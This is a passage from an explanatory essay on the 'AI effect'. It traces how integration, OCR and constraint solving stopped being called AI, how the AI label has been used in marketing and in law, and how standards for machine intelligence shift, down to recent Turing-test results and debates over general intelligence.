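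A professional community for computer algebra was forming before Moses finished his thesis. *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025) credits much of it to Jean Sammet, who also helped create the business programming language COBOL. She led the design of FORMAC, the first commercially successful language for computer algebra, was mainly responsible for a 1966 conference that grew into the field's annual meeting, and founded the field's professional society. AI researchers thus worked on the problem alongside algebra programmers and mathematicians, and a mathematician provided the guarantee that made integration dependable.

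MIT's programmers put Moses's integrator into Macsyma, a large algebra system they began in 1968. In 1982 MIT licensed Macsyma to Symbolics, which made computers for AI research. Maxima is a free descendant of Macsyma. Engineers today call an "integrate" command in such systems and expect it to work.

A solved problem can also come to be called AI again. In 2019 Guillaume Lample and François Charton of Facebook trained a neural network to integrate from examples and published the result as AI research. On problems they had generated themselves, the network solved more than the commercial program Mathematica, which was limited to 30 seconds per problem. However, all of those problems had answers, and the network had no way to prove that an integral doesn't exist.

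### Reading print

Optical character recognition, or OCR, turns a picture of text into text. Gustav Tauschek, an Austrian engineer, patented a reading machine in 1929 that compared each printed letter with letter-shaped stencils by shining light through them. David Shepard, an American codebreaker, built a more practical reader in 1951 and founded the Intelligent Machines Research Corporation to sell it. One of its first customers was *Reader's Digest*, which used the machine to turn typed sales reports into punched cards.

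For a long time, engineers made text easier for machines to read by changing how it was printed. In 1968 American standards bodies adopted OCR-A, a typeface whose letters are hard to confuse, and businesses printed bills and forms in it. Firms could then buy a reliable reading machine, although nobody had solved the problem of reading ordinary print. In the 1970s Ray Kurzweil's company worked on that problem and developed software that recognised many typefaces. The software went on sale in 1976 in a machine that read books aloud to blind people.

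By the 1990s researchers had agreed on a basic measure of OCR accuracy, the share of characters that a program got right. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, ran annual tests of commercial programs, and researchers in document analysis had held their own international conference since 1991. On a page of 2,000 characters, 99% accuracy leaves 20 mistakes to correct and 99.9% leaves two, so a buyer could estimate the labour cost of correcting each program's output.

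*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, by Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou and colleagues at AT&T (1998), described a neural network that read the amounts on bank cheques. Banks considered such a system worth buying if it read half the cheques correctly, got no more than 1% wrong and passed the rest to a clerk. On a test with business cheques, the network read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Banks were soon using it on several million cheques a day. It read far less well than a person, but it usually rejected the cheques it was likely to get wrong, which mattered more to the banks.

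The US Postal Service organised its work in the same way. When a sorting machine couldn't read an address, it sent a picture of the envelope to a clerk at a screen, who typed in the missing part. The service had 55 centres for this work in 1997 and closed nearly all of them over the next two decades as the software improved. Meanwhile, OCR became free for programmers to use. Hewlett-Packard developed Tesseract, an OCR program, between 1985 and the mid-1990s and released it as free software in 2005. Google paid for its further development.

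### Constraint solving

A constraint problem asks for values that satisfy a list of rules, such as a time for each talk at a conference or a gate for each aircraft. The best-known early method came from machine vision research. In 1972 David Waltz, at MIT, wrote a program that worked out which lines in a drawing of blocks were edges, cracks or shadows. Each corner had many possible interpretations, but neighbouring corners had to agree about the line that joined them. The program removed an interpretation of a corner if a neighbouring corner had none that agreed with it, and repeated this until nothing more changed. Often only one interpretation of the drawing was left.

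The same method works on a timetable. Ann, Bob and Cat must speak one at a time, at 9, 10 and 11. Ann must come before Bob, and Cat is free only at 10. Because Ann comes before Bob, she can't speak at 11 and he can't speak at 9. Cat takes 10, which leaves 9 for Ann and 11 for Bob, so the program doesn't have to guess. On harder problems it does, but after each guess it crosses out more options, and it backtracks when a speaker has no slots left.

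In 1977, Alan Mackworth, a researcher in Canada, generalized the method beyond drawings of blocks. The French company ILOG, founded in 1987, sold it as a library that programmers could add to their own software. Researchers in the field have held an annual conference since 1995 and an annual contest for solvers since 2008. IBM bought ILOG in 2009, and Google now includes a constraint solver in a free software package.

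The buyers of these tools rarely asked for AI. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on AI companies, describes several firms that sold scheduling and configuration software to industry. One of them, Ascent Technology, came out of MIT's AI laboratory and built a system for Continental Airlines that assigned aircraft to gates, a job airlines had done with magnets on a board. Only a small part of the product was an expert system, which applied rules taken from human specialists. Most of the work was connecting the product to the airline's other software. Delta later used Ascent's software at its Atlanta hub, where Phillips put the savings at $50,000 to $100,000 a day.

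Another firm, Trilogy, combined constraints with rules to check that the parts of a complicated order would work together. Its first big contract, with Hewlett-Packard, was worth $3.5 million. A third, i2, made software for planning factory production and had revenues of $362 million in 1998. Its founder, who had worked in the AI laboratory at Texas Instruments, said that computers had previously been too expensive for this kind of planning. Phillips contrasts these companies with those of the early 1980s, many of which sold general-purpose tools for building expert systems, often to customers who didn't know how to use them.

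### The common path

The three histories have enough in common to sketch the usual path:

| Stage | Integration | Reading print | Constraint solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact statement of the problem | Find a formula or prove there is none | Get the most characters right | Find values that satisfy every rule |
| A method with known limits | Risch's procedure, late 1960s | Readers that reject doubtful cases, 1990s | Crossing out and backtracking, 1970s |
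| A separate community | Conference from 1966 | Conference from 1991 | Conference from 1995 |
| A ready-made component | Macsyma, Maple | Tesseract | ILOG's library |
| What buyers pay for | Correct answers, quickly | Less typing per page or cheque | Cheaper schedules that work |

The order varies a lot. People bought OCR machines about forty years before the field had its own international conference, because they could limit the problem to certain typefaces. The computer algebra community formed before the method with the strongest guarantee existed. "Known limits" also means different things. Risch proved what his procedure would do, but AT&T could only measure how often its network misread a cheque. Constraint solvers give correct answers, but nobody can predict how long a new problem will take, because a few extra rules can increase the run time from seconds to days.

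Dictation fits the path fairly well. In 1971 ARPA replaced a vague hope with a numerical target, and word error rate later became the usual measure. Programmers can now download a recogniser or rent one by the minute. But many speech researchers had belonged to acoustics and electrical engineering from the start, so they didn't have to leave AI to form their own community.

Photo tagging went through the stages much faster. ImageNet provided an exact statement of the problem, AlexNet provided the method, and other programmers could soon download trained networks. A photo tagger's limits are less clear than a cheque reader's, since nobody can list every kind of photograph it will mislabel. Photo tagging also became routine just as companies were becoming keen to advertise AI, so it kept the AI label more than OCR did.

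### "As soon as it works"

AI researchers have complained for decades that their successes leave the field. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, called it an "odd paradox" that working programs were absorbed into the fields that used them, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in an essay in Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that successful lines of AI research tend to become separate specialities. Bostrom told CNN in 2006 that much advanced AI had found its way into general applications and that people stop calling something AI once it is common and useful enough.

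The best-known version of this idea, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is attributed to John McCarthy but may not be his. O'Toole (2024), who runs a website on the origins of quotations, traced it in *Quote*, a message to an American Dialect Society mailing list. The earliest attribution to McCarthy he found was by computer scientist Bertrand Meyer in October 2011, after McCarthy had died. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and two later books all cite a 2012 article by Moshe Vardi for the saying. McCarthy may well have said it, but no record from his lifetime has turned up.

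The idea dates back to at least 1971, when Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, credited his colleague Bertram Raphael with calling AI a collective name for problems that people don't yet know how to solve properly by computer. Of the fifteen dated versions that O'Toole lists, nine come from 1982 to 1985, when companies were investing heavily in expert systems. The collapse came later in the decade, so researchers' need for consolation after losing their funding doesn't fully explain the joke.

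Its versions also make different claims. According to one from May 1982, if something is useful, it isn't AI. Another, from that September, holds that it isn't AI if you can understand how it works. A bank clerk who relied on the cheque reader made it useful without understanding it, and a mathematician can understand Risch's procedure without finding a use for it. (Whether either change is a good reason to withhold the word "intelligence" is a separate question.)

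The people who repeat these sayings mostly work in AI and have an interest in the field getting credit. Their complaint fits constraint solving, where a method from an AI laboratory ended up in airline software without being called AI. It fits integration less well, because part of the success came from people who had never called their work AI.

### Money and the name

McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer research project. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026), a linguist and prominent critic of AI companies, says it was a marketing term even then, because it grouped unrelated problems, appealed to funders and kept the project apart from cybernetics, a rival field. She argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. That fits the history of integration, OCR and constraint solving, which had little in common as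 software. Her claim that today's AI consists of separate, purpose-built systems is harder to accept, since one general-purpose model can now translate, label photographs and write code.

Bender notes that when funding for AI collapsed, researchers kept working on its separate problems, often without using the name. In 2005, the *New York Times* reported that at the field's low point some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. According to Phillips, most investors avoided AI firms in the early 1990s, so companies also avoided the term and described their products as knowledge management or customer service software. She lists thirteen AI firms of the 1980s and what had happened to them by 1999. Three had gone bankrupt, and she describes what the others sold without using the words "artificial intelligence". Ascent's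 founder, Patrick Winston, had directed MIT's AI laboratory, and Phillips suggests that this may have hurt his chances with investors.

In September 1997 Winston chaired a briefing for executives at MIT. In *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, he summarised the briefing's first message as "AI is back", with examples of products from Microsoft, General Electric and Disney.

After deep learning took off, the incentive reversed. Artzi writes in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* that the name "AI" came to machine learning researchers from outside, through funding programmes and publicity, and that they didn't adopt it willingly. Companies were less reluctant. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures looked at 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI was important to what they sold. Others had classified some of those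 firms, so the firms weren't responsible for all of the exaggeration. But MMC also found that AI start-ups attracted 15–50% more investment than other software companies, so misclassified firms had a good reason not to correct the mistake.

US authorities have since taken several companies to task for AI claims that weren't true:

- In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it used machine learning on their data to choose investments, and it had no such system.
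- In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission announced a case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000.
- In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. According to the charges, he claimed that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand.

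In each of these cases, the authorities only had to show that a company's product didn't do what the company had promised, so they didn't have to decide what AI is. A firm that sells an ordinary constraint solver as "AI-powered" may be exaggerating, but its product does the job, and the description is consistent with many textbooks.

### Where the law draws the line

The European Union had to define AI because its AI Act imposes duties on those who make and use it. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) explains how the Commission interprets this definition. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

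The Commission leaves several kinds of software out of the legal definition of AI because it considers their capacity to infer too limited. They include basic data processing, some long-established methods of mathematical optimisation, very simple statistical predictions and "classical heuristics". Its example of a classical heuristic is essentially a traditional chess program, which scores positions with a hand-written formula and doesn't learn from data. Such programs, which researchers once treated as a central test of AI, therefore appear to fall outside the definition. Stockfish, which scores positions with a trained neural network, would presumably count as AI.

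That line is hard to defend in principle. The Commission counts systems that reason from rules and facts supplied by experts as AI, and mentions early expert systems for medical diagnosis. Those don't learn from data either, and a chess program that looks several moves ahead arguably works out more for itself than one that follows a chain of medical rules. The line is easier to defend on practical grounds, because businesses have used conventional optimisation for decades, and a definition that included all of it would make them check a huge amount of familiar software against a law written for newer risks. Where the line falls matters little for chess programs, which would face few duties anyway, but it could matter for a lender that ranks loan applicants with a simple formula.

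### Do users notice?

Many people don't think of their everyday software as AI. Gallup (2025), in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, asked American adults about navigation apps, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites, social media and virtual assistants. In the previous week, 99% had used at least one of them, but 64% didn't realise they were using AI.

The Pew Research Center found a similar gap two years earlier. In *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023), it gave about 11,000 American adults six multiple-choice questions about which everyday products use AI. Only 30% got them all right. About two thirds knew that fitness trackers use AI to analyse activity, but only about half knew that email services use it to identify spam. Spam filters are older and more familiar, so the result is consistent with the idea that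 people stop noticing AI once they're used to it.

Both surveys depend on what their researchers count as AI. Weather forecasts, for example, improved for decades mainly because of physical simulations on faster computers, although forecasters now use machine learning too. Someone who says her weather app isn't AI may be using the word more narrowly than Gallup did, and the Commission might agree with her about some of the software. The surveys are good evidence that people don't apply the label to familiar products, but weaker evidence that they're mistaken about how those products work.

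### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect today's AI to follow the same path as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and the slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power.

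Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last step to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is software that the medical records company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases and gave many false alarms. It relied partly on whether the patient was already receiving antibiotics, so some warnings came after a doctor had spotted the problem.

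The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that general-purpose models spread differently because individuals can use them without waiting for their employers to reorganise. Soon after chatbots appeared, lawyers and doctors began asking them for help, whatever the official rules were. The group also expects AI to speed up AI research, which would require only a few companies to adopt it.

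The older cases mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. More than twenty years passed between SAINT and the commercial sale of Macsyma, and fifteen between Waltz's program and the founding of ILOG. Google's photo search became a product quickly, but it isn't evidence that workplaces adopt new technology quickly, because nobody had to reorganise their work to use it. General-purpose models shorten one part of the process, because a user can describe a new task in a sentence instead of waiting for a company to build a component for it. Users still need to measure how often the models make mistakes. AT&T's cheque reader was worth buying because it got only 1% of cheques wrong and sent the doubtful ones to a clerk. A bank that used a general-purpose model for the same job would still have to find out how often it misread an amount without flagging it.

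## Why is the word "intelligence" withdrawn from machines that succeed, and is that right?

A bank can buy a cheque reader without deciding whether the machine is intelligent. Researchers and philosophers have argued over that question since the first computers, and several noticed early that people stop calling a machine intelligent once it succeeds. Unlike the loss of a product's "AI" label, this changes what people think intelligence is.

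### What the early remarks actually said

Alan Turing described the change before anyone had run a chess program on a computer. In a 1948 report, he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are little tempted to call it intelligent, so one person may find a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not.

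Turing had tried a rough version of this. He devised a set of rules for playing chess, and an operator followed them with pencil and paper. A weak player in another room received moves either from this "paper machine" or from a second weak player, and might find it quite difficult to tell which. Turing reported that playing against such a machine gave a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive.

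In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing applied the same idea to people. He said that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. He added that one might then be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. In 1971 Donald Michie passed on nearly the same joke about AI, that it is a name for unsolved problems.

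Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, argues that Turing considered the observer's reaction part of what intelligence is. Some philosophers similarly define a red thing as one that looks red to normal people in normal light. Turing's imitation game, now called the Turing test, would then specify the normal conditions for intelligence. In the game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, on almost any subject, and tries to tell them apart.

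Proudfoot's reading explains two of Turing's rules better than the views of most readers, who have taken the game to be a test of the machine's behaviour or a source of evidence about its inner workings. The judge must be an average person, not an expert on machines, and nobody may look at how the machine finds its answers. An engineer who wanted to know how the machine worked would want an expert judge who could look inside.

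Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote the best-known account of how people become disappointed in a program once it is explained to them. In the introduction to his 1966 paper *ELIZA*, he wrote that when a program is explained in plain enough language, "its magic crumbles away" and people see only a collection of procedures. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

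Weizenbaum went on to say that he wanted readers to change their opinion of his own program in this way, though people often quote the passage as a complaint about ungrateful observers. ELIZA held typed conversations by rearranging what the user wrote. As Bender describes it, the program swapped "you" and "I" and added stock phrases, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?". The word "everybody" could trigger a question about whom in particular the user had in mind. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects the patient's words back, a role that requires hardly any knowledge of the world.

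The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually quoted as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. That wording comes from Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which named the remark "Tesler's Theorem". In *CV*, a page of his sayings and coinages, Tesler writes that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", in about 1970. His version is about the concept of intelligence, while Hofstadter's could be about which problems belong to a research field. Hofstadter's version appeared in print first, as Tesler wrote his correction decades later. But Hofstadter introduced the theorem by saying that people stop considering a mental ability essential to "real thinking" once someone has programmed it, which is much closer to what Tesler remembered than to the slogan.

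Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave *Wired* another version in March 2002. He said that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops being magical and we say that it's "just a computation". Two months later, Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) quoted the first half and completed it in its own words, with "boring old computing". In the full quotation, Brooks is reporting what people say about a solved problem, not endorsing it.

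### Three possible reasons

Turing, Weizenbaum and Brooks all suggest that people withdraw the word because they now understand how the machine works. If so, people should withdraw it when they learn the explanation, not when the machine succeeds, and those who never learn how it works should go on calling it intelligent. Garry Kasparov's reaction to Deep Blue fits this well. In the first game of their 1996 match, the computer gave up a pawn in a way that struck him as deeply human, and he wrote in *Time* that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. He later learned that it had calculated far enough ahead to find moves that won the pawn back. He then asked whether a move he might have made himself was still intelligent if the computer had made it for completely different reasons.

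Loss of mystery doesn't justify withdrawing the word "intelligence", though. If explaining a process were enough to show that it isn't intelligent, a complete neuroscientific explanation of human thought would show that humans aren't intelligent. A good explanation may show that a particular process is crude, as it did with ELIZA, but then the reason to withdraw the word is that the process is crude, not that someone has explained it.

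Tesler says instead that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. In 2004 the computer scientist Michael Kearns similarly suggested to the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that people may be trying to preserve a special role for themselves. If this is right, we would expect people to withdraw the word "intelligence" once a machine succeeds, whether or not anyone understands its method, and to do the same with animals.

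Animals are a useful test because nobody can explain a chimpanzee's abilities by reading its program. Before 1960, scientists commonly treated toolmaking as a mark of humanity. Then Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees strip the leaves from twigs and use them to fish for termites, and writers on human uniqueness came to rely more on other abilities, such as language. A wish to stay special can explain that shift, and so can the fact that the old claim about toolmaking was false, but loss of mystery can't.

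The remaining possibility is that people believed the task required general intelligence and corrected that belief when a machine did it without any. If so, whether they stop calling the machine intelligent should depend on what else it can do. They should stop if it plays superb chess and nothing else, but they should have more reason to continue if it plays chess, writes decent essays and learns a new card game from its rules.

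The founders' hopes make this explanation more plausible. According to Prospect, they took up unrelated problems such as chess, translation and speech because they hoped that solving them would point towards a general theory of machine intelligence. By that standard, a handwriting recogniser that contributed nothing to such a theory was a disappointment, even if it sold well.

### How reading about AI changes what people value

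In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Santoro and Monin tested people's wish for humans to stay special in five studies with 5,111 participants in all. They first asked people to rate how capable humans and AI were on 20 attributes. People rated humans higher on every one. The researchers used "shared" for attributes where the gap was small, such as using logic or language, and "distinctive" for those where it was large, such as having a personality or beliefs.

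In the main experiment, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or a text about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctive attributes such as morality and relationships.

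The two groups differed only in what they had read, so the article must have caused the difference, but the effect could still be small. With some 400 people in each group, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations would be statistically significant. If ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would put about 56% of the people who read about AI above the other group's average rating for these attributes, instead of 50%. The experiment also measured opinions minutes after the reading. Santoro and Monin leave open whether people will get used to news about AI and stop adjusting.

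These results support Tesler's explanation only indirectly, because the researchers asked about being human, not about being intelligent. Someone can decide that kindness matters more than logic to being human and still think that logic takes intelligence. She may even have been persuaded that machines are intelligent, and concluded that intelligence isn't what makes people human.

Machines that seem to have feelings may have the opposite effect. *AI-induced dehumanization*, a study of how people treat human employees, found that when software shows social and emotional abilities, people attribute a humanlike mind to it. Their opinion of actual people then moves towards their lower opinion of the software, and they treat those people worse. The effect weakened when the software also had abilities that no human could have, which made the difference between people and software obvious again.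 People therefore don't always defend human uniqueness when a machine comes close to it. Whether they do may depend on how similar the machine seems, and chess computers and the AI described in a magazine article are much less like a person than a sympathetic chatbot is.

### When the correction is right

Chess is the clearest case of a mistaken belief about what a task requires. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program that could beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, as temperamental as a person and capable of being bored with chess.

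Deep Blue showed that this was wrong. It beat Kasparov with search and an evaluation function, and it could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter had said after the 1996 match that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said that one can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping wings. A year later Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He said that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

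McDermott and Hofstadter can both be right, since they were answering different questions. McDermott argued that Deep Blue did something worth calling thought within chess. Hofstadter gave up the claim that success at chess is a sign of intelligence in general, and the evidence supported him, because anyone could check that Deep Blue had no other abilities.

People are poor judges of which tasks need intelligence partly because they judge by effort. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, so we use them without noticing any effort, while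 abstract reasoning is recent and still clumsy enough to feel like work. Brooks added that early researchers had equated intelligence with what "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and calculus.

Machines managed some tasks that people find hard before some that people find easy. SAINT solved first-year calculus problems in 1961, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Even a small child can tell a cup from a chair, but machines didn't match a practised person at labelling photographs until 2015.

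Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox mostly describes which problems researchers choose to work on. Tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as sorting a short list, don't interest AI researchers, and they tend to ignore tasks that are hopeless for both. The remaining tasks are hard for one and easy for the other, so they will show Moravec's pattern even if human difficulty and machine difficulty are unrelated. This is a serious objection to using the paradox to predict what machines will do next. It weakens the case for reclassifying chess much less, because that case only requires that human effort be an unreliable guide to machine difficulty, which it would be if the two were unrelated.

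In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a definition that would have avoided the mistake about chess. He separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills and reserves "intelligence" for the second. Enough built-in knowledge or enough practice can buy almost any level of skill, so a high score reveals little unless we know what it cost. Without its weighting terms, his measure is an average, over many tasks, of this ratio:

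difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The top line stands for how far the situations a system must handle differ from those it has prepared for. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 40 units of experience and the other 990. The totals are 50 and 1,000, so the first scores twenty times as high although both play equally well. Deep Blue would score close to zero, since its engineers and the grandmasters who advised them supplied nearly everything it knew about chess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, does better because it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from little more than their rules. But it played about 44 million games against itself to learn chess, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

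Nobody can calculate Chollet's full measure, because it depends on the length of the shortest possible program for a task, which no general procedure can find. The measure also reflects a choice about what to value. An employer who needs a contract checked cares how well the system checks it and has no reason to care how many contracts the system needed for training. But the distinction between skill and efficiency in learning explains how someone could be impressed by a machine's performance and still, in good faith, decline to call it intelligent.

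### Standards that move only after a machine meets them

The opposing argument starts from timing. Few people said in 1980 that chess was a poor test of intelligence, but many said so in 1997, after a machine had won. If people found the flaws in their tests by thinking about them, they would sometimes find them before a machine passed. When they repeatedly find them only afterwards, it looks as though they had already decided that the machine wasn't intelligent.

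The pattern also has innocent explanations. A machine's success is often the evidence that a test was flawed, since nobody could be sure that search alone would win at chess until it did. The public standard can also seem to move without anyone changing their mind, because someone who thought chess was a good test may fall silent after 1997 while someone who always doubted it speaks up.

We can judge whether people are withdrawing the word honestly by what they committed to beforehand. A critic who names a test, a pass mark and what a pass would show can't quietly change them later. An objection to the test also counts if it was on record before a machine passed. Someone who did neither may still be right to drop a test, but needs a reason other than the machine's success, such as Deep Blue's inability to do anything but play chess. The same reason must also apply to people. Anyone who says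 a machine isn't intelligent because it makes silly mistakes outside its training has to explain why a professor who can't change a tyre is still intelligent.

Fixing a standard in advance doesn't make it a good one. Hofstadter's prediction about chess was public and specific, and it was wrong.

Chollet published a set of visual puzzles, called ARC, to test how well people and programs pick up new rules from a few examples. As systems improved, he and his colleagues released two harder sets. He had said in 2024, before either new set came out, that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that rule, each new set is another attempt to find such tasks, though it could look like a change of standard. The rule is hard to apply conclusively, because failing to find such a task doesn't prove that none exists.

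### A machine passes the Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran Turing's game with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each judge held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then said which they thought was the person. The researchers had registered their plan in advance. They told some of the language models to play a shy young person who knew internet slang.

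| Program | Judges who took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played the character, judges took it for human more often than they did the actual humans. In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Judges identified GPT-4.5 correctly 27% of the time with the character and 64% of the time without it. Both results meet Turing's mark, about 25 years later than he predicted.

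Turing's 70% was a forecast, however, not a definition of passing. As Proudfoot explains, a machine does well in Turing's game if it fools the judge at least as often as a man pretending to be a woman would. Jones and Bergen didn't run that comparison. But if judges had no idea which player was the woman, the man would fool them about half the time, and 73% is well above that.

Anyone who accepted the test before 2025 therefore has to accept the result or say what they have learned since. Many critics never accepted the test. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could in principle pass by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation, with no more intelligence than a jukebox. Bender thinks Weizenbaum's program had already made the problem apparent in 1966, because the game requires a machine to simulate conversation but not to mean anything by it. Both arguments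 can be disputed, but neither critic changed standards when a machine passed.

The table partly supports the critics. ELIZA, a program from 1966, convinced nearly a quarter of the judges that it was human and slightly outdid GPT-4o, which can write a competent essay, so the game can't be measuring general ability very closely. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, some judges decided that ELIZA was too bad to be a modern program and must be an uncooperative person. A change of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model more capable, though a person might gain something similar by putting on an accent.

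In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a stricter version of the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. Someone who says five minutes of small talk is too easy can point to these terms, which both men accepted more than twenty years before GPT-4.5.

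### Do the newest models have general intelligence?

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the same university, and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They wrote that a generally intelligent system needs enough breadth and depth, but doesn't have to be perfect or master every field, since no human does. They pointed to the Turing test result and to the models' work in mathematics and science. They also suggested that many objections demand more of machines than of people.

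Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, denies that any of them is intelligent. He argues that they still make up facts and reason unreliably when a problem differs from their training data. People make mistakes too, so his argument depends on the models making mistakes that a person with the same apparent knowledge wouldn't make.

Marcus did commit himself beforehand. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet about 2029 and listed five things that he thought AI would still be unable to do:

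- watch a film and explain what is happening and why
- read a novel and answer searching questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

Marcus would lose if AI managed three of the five tasks. Musk didn't take the bet, but anyone can still use the list to hold Marcus to his word. The list is also reasonably fair to people. An ordinary adult who can cook would pass with the film, the novel and the kitchen, while a model without a robot body would need the film, the novel and either the code or the proofs. If a system does three of the five and Marcus asks for something else, it will be fair to accuse him of moving the goalposts.

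The same test applies to those who say that machines are already intelligent. Chen and his colleagues published their definition when the models they had in mind already existed, and a definition can be adjusted to include a machine as easily as to exclude one. Their best defence is that they also relied on Turing's test, which is as old as the field.

Chen and his colleagues disagree with critics like Chollet largely about what to measure, and no new benchmark result will settle that. They count the abilities a system has, however much training those took, while Chollet measures how efficiently it learns new ones. A model trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes can do very well by the first standard and poorly by the second.

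## Are new capabilities arriving more often than they used to?

Chen and his colleagues judge machines by how many things they can do. Their approach can also be used to ask whether that number is growing faster than before. A list of machines' achievements made today would almost certainly show a speed-up even if there hadn't been one, so the obvious method, dating each achievement and counting them by decade, is unreliable.

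### How a list of achievements misleads

A list made from memory leaves out successes that are no longer called AI, such as symbolic integration and constraint solving. When AI is in fashion, companies call ordinary software AI, which adds recent entries that wouldn't have qualified twenty years earlier. People also describe recent work in finer detail. A writer might count the speech recognisers of the 1970s as one achievement but count dictation, captions and phone calls separately for the 2010s.

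In a hypothetical history, exactly four abilities reach human level every decade. The table shows how the count changes as these habits are added one by one.

| Rule for making the list | 1986–95 | 1996–2005 | 2006–15 | 2016–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ability counts once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave out what people no longer call AI | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Add ordinary software sold as AI | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
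| Split some recent entries into parts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

In the last row, the count at least doubles every decade, although the history is the same. Counting systems instead of abilities could also show a slowdown. If one general-purpose model supplied all four abilities of the last decade, the counts would be 4, 4, 4 and 1.

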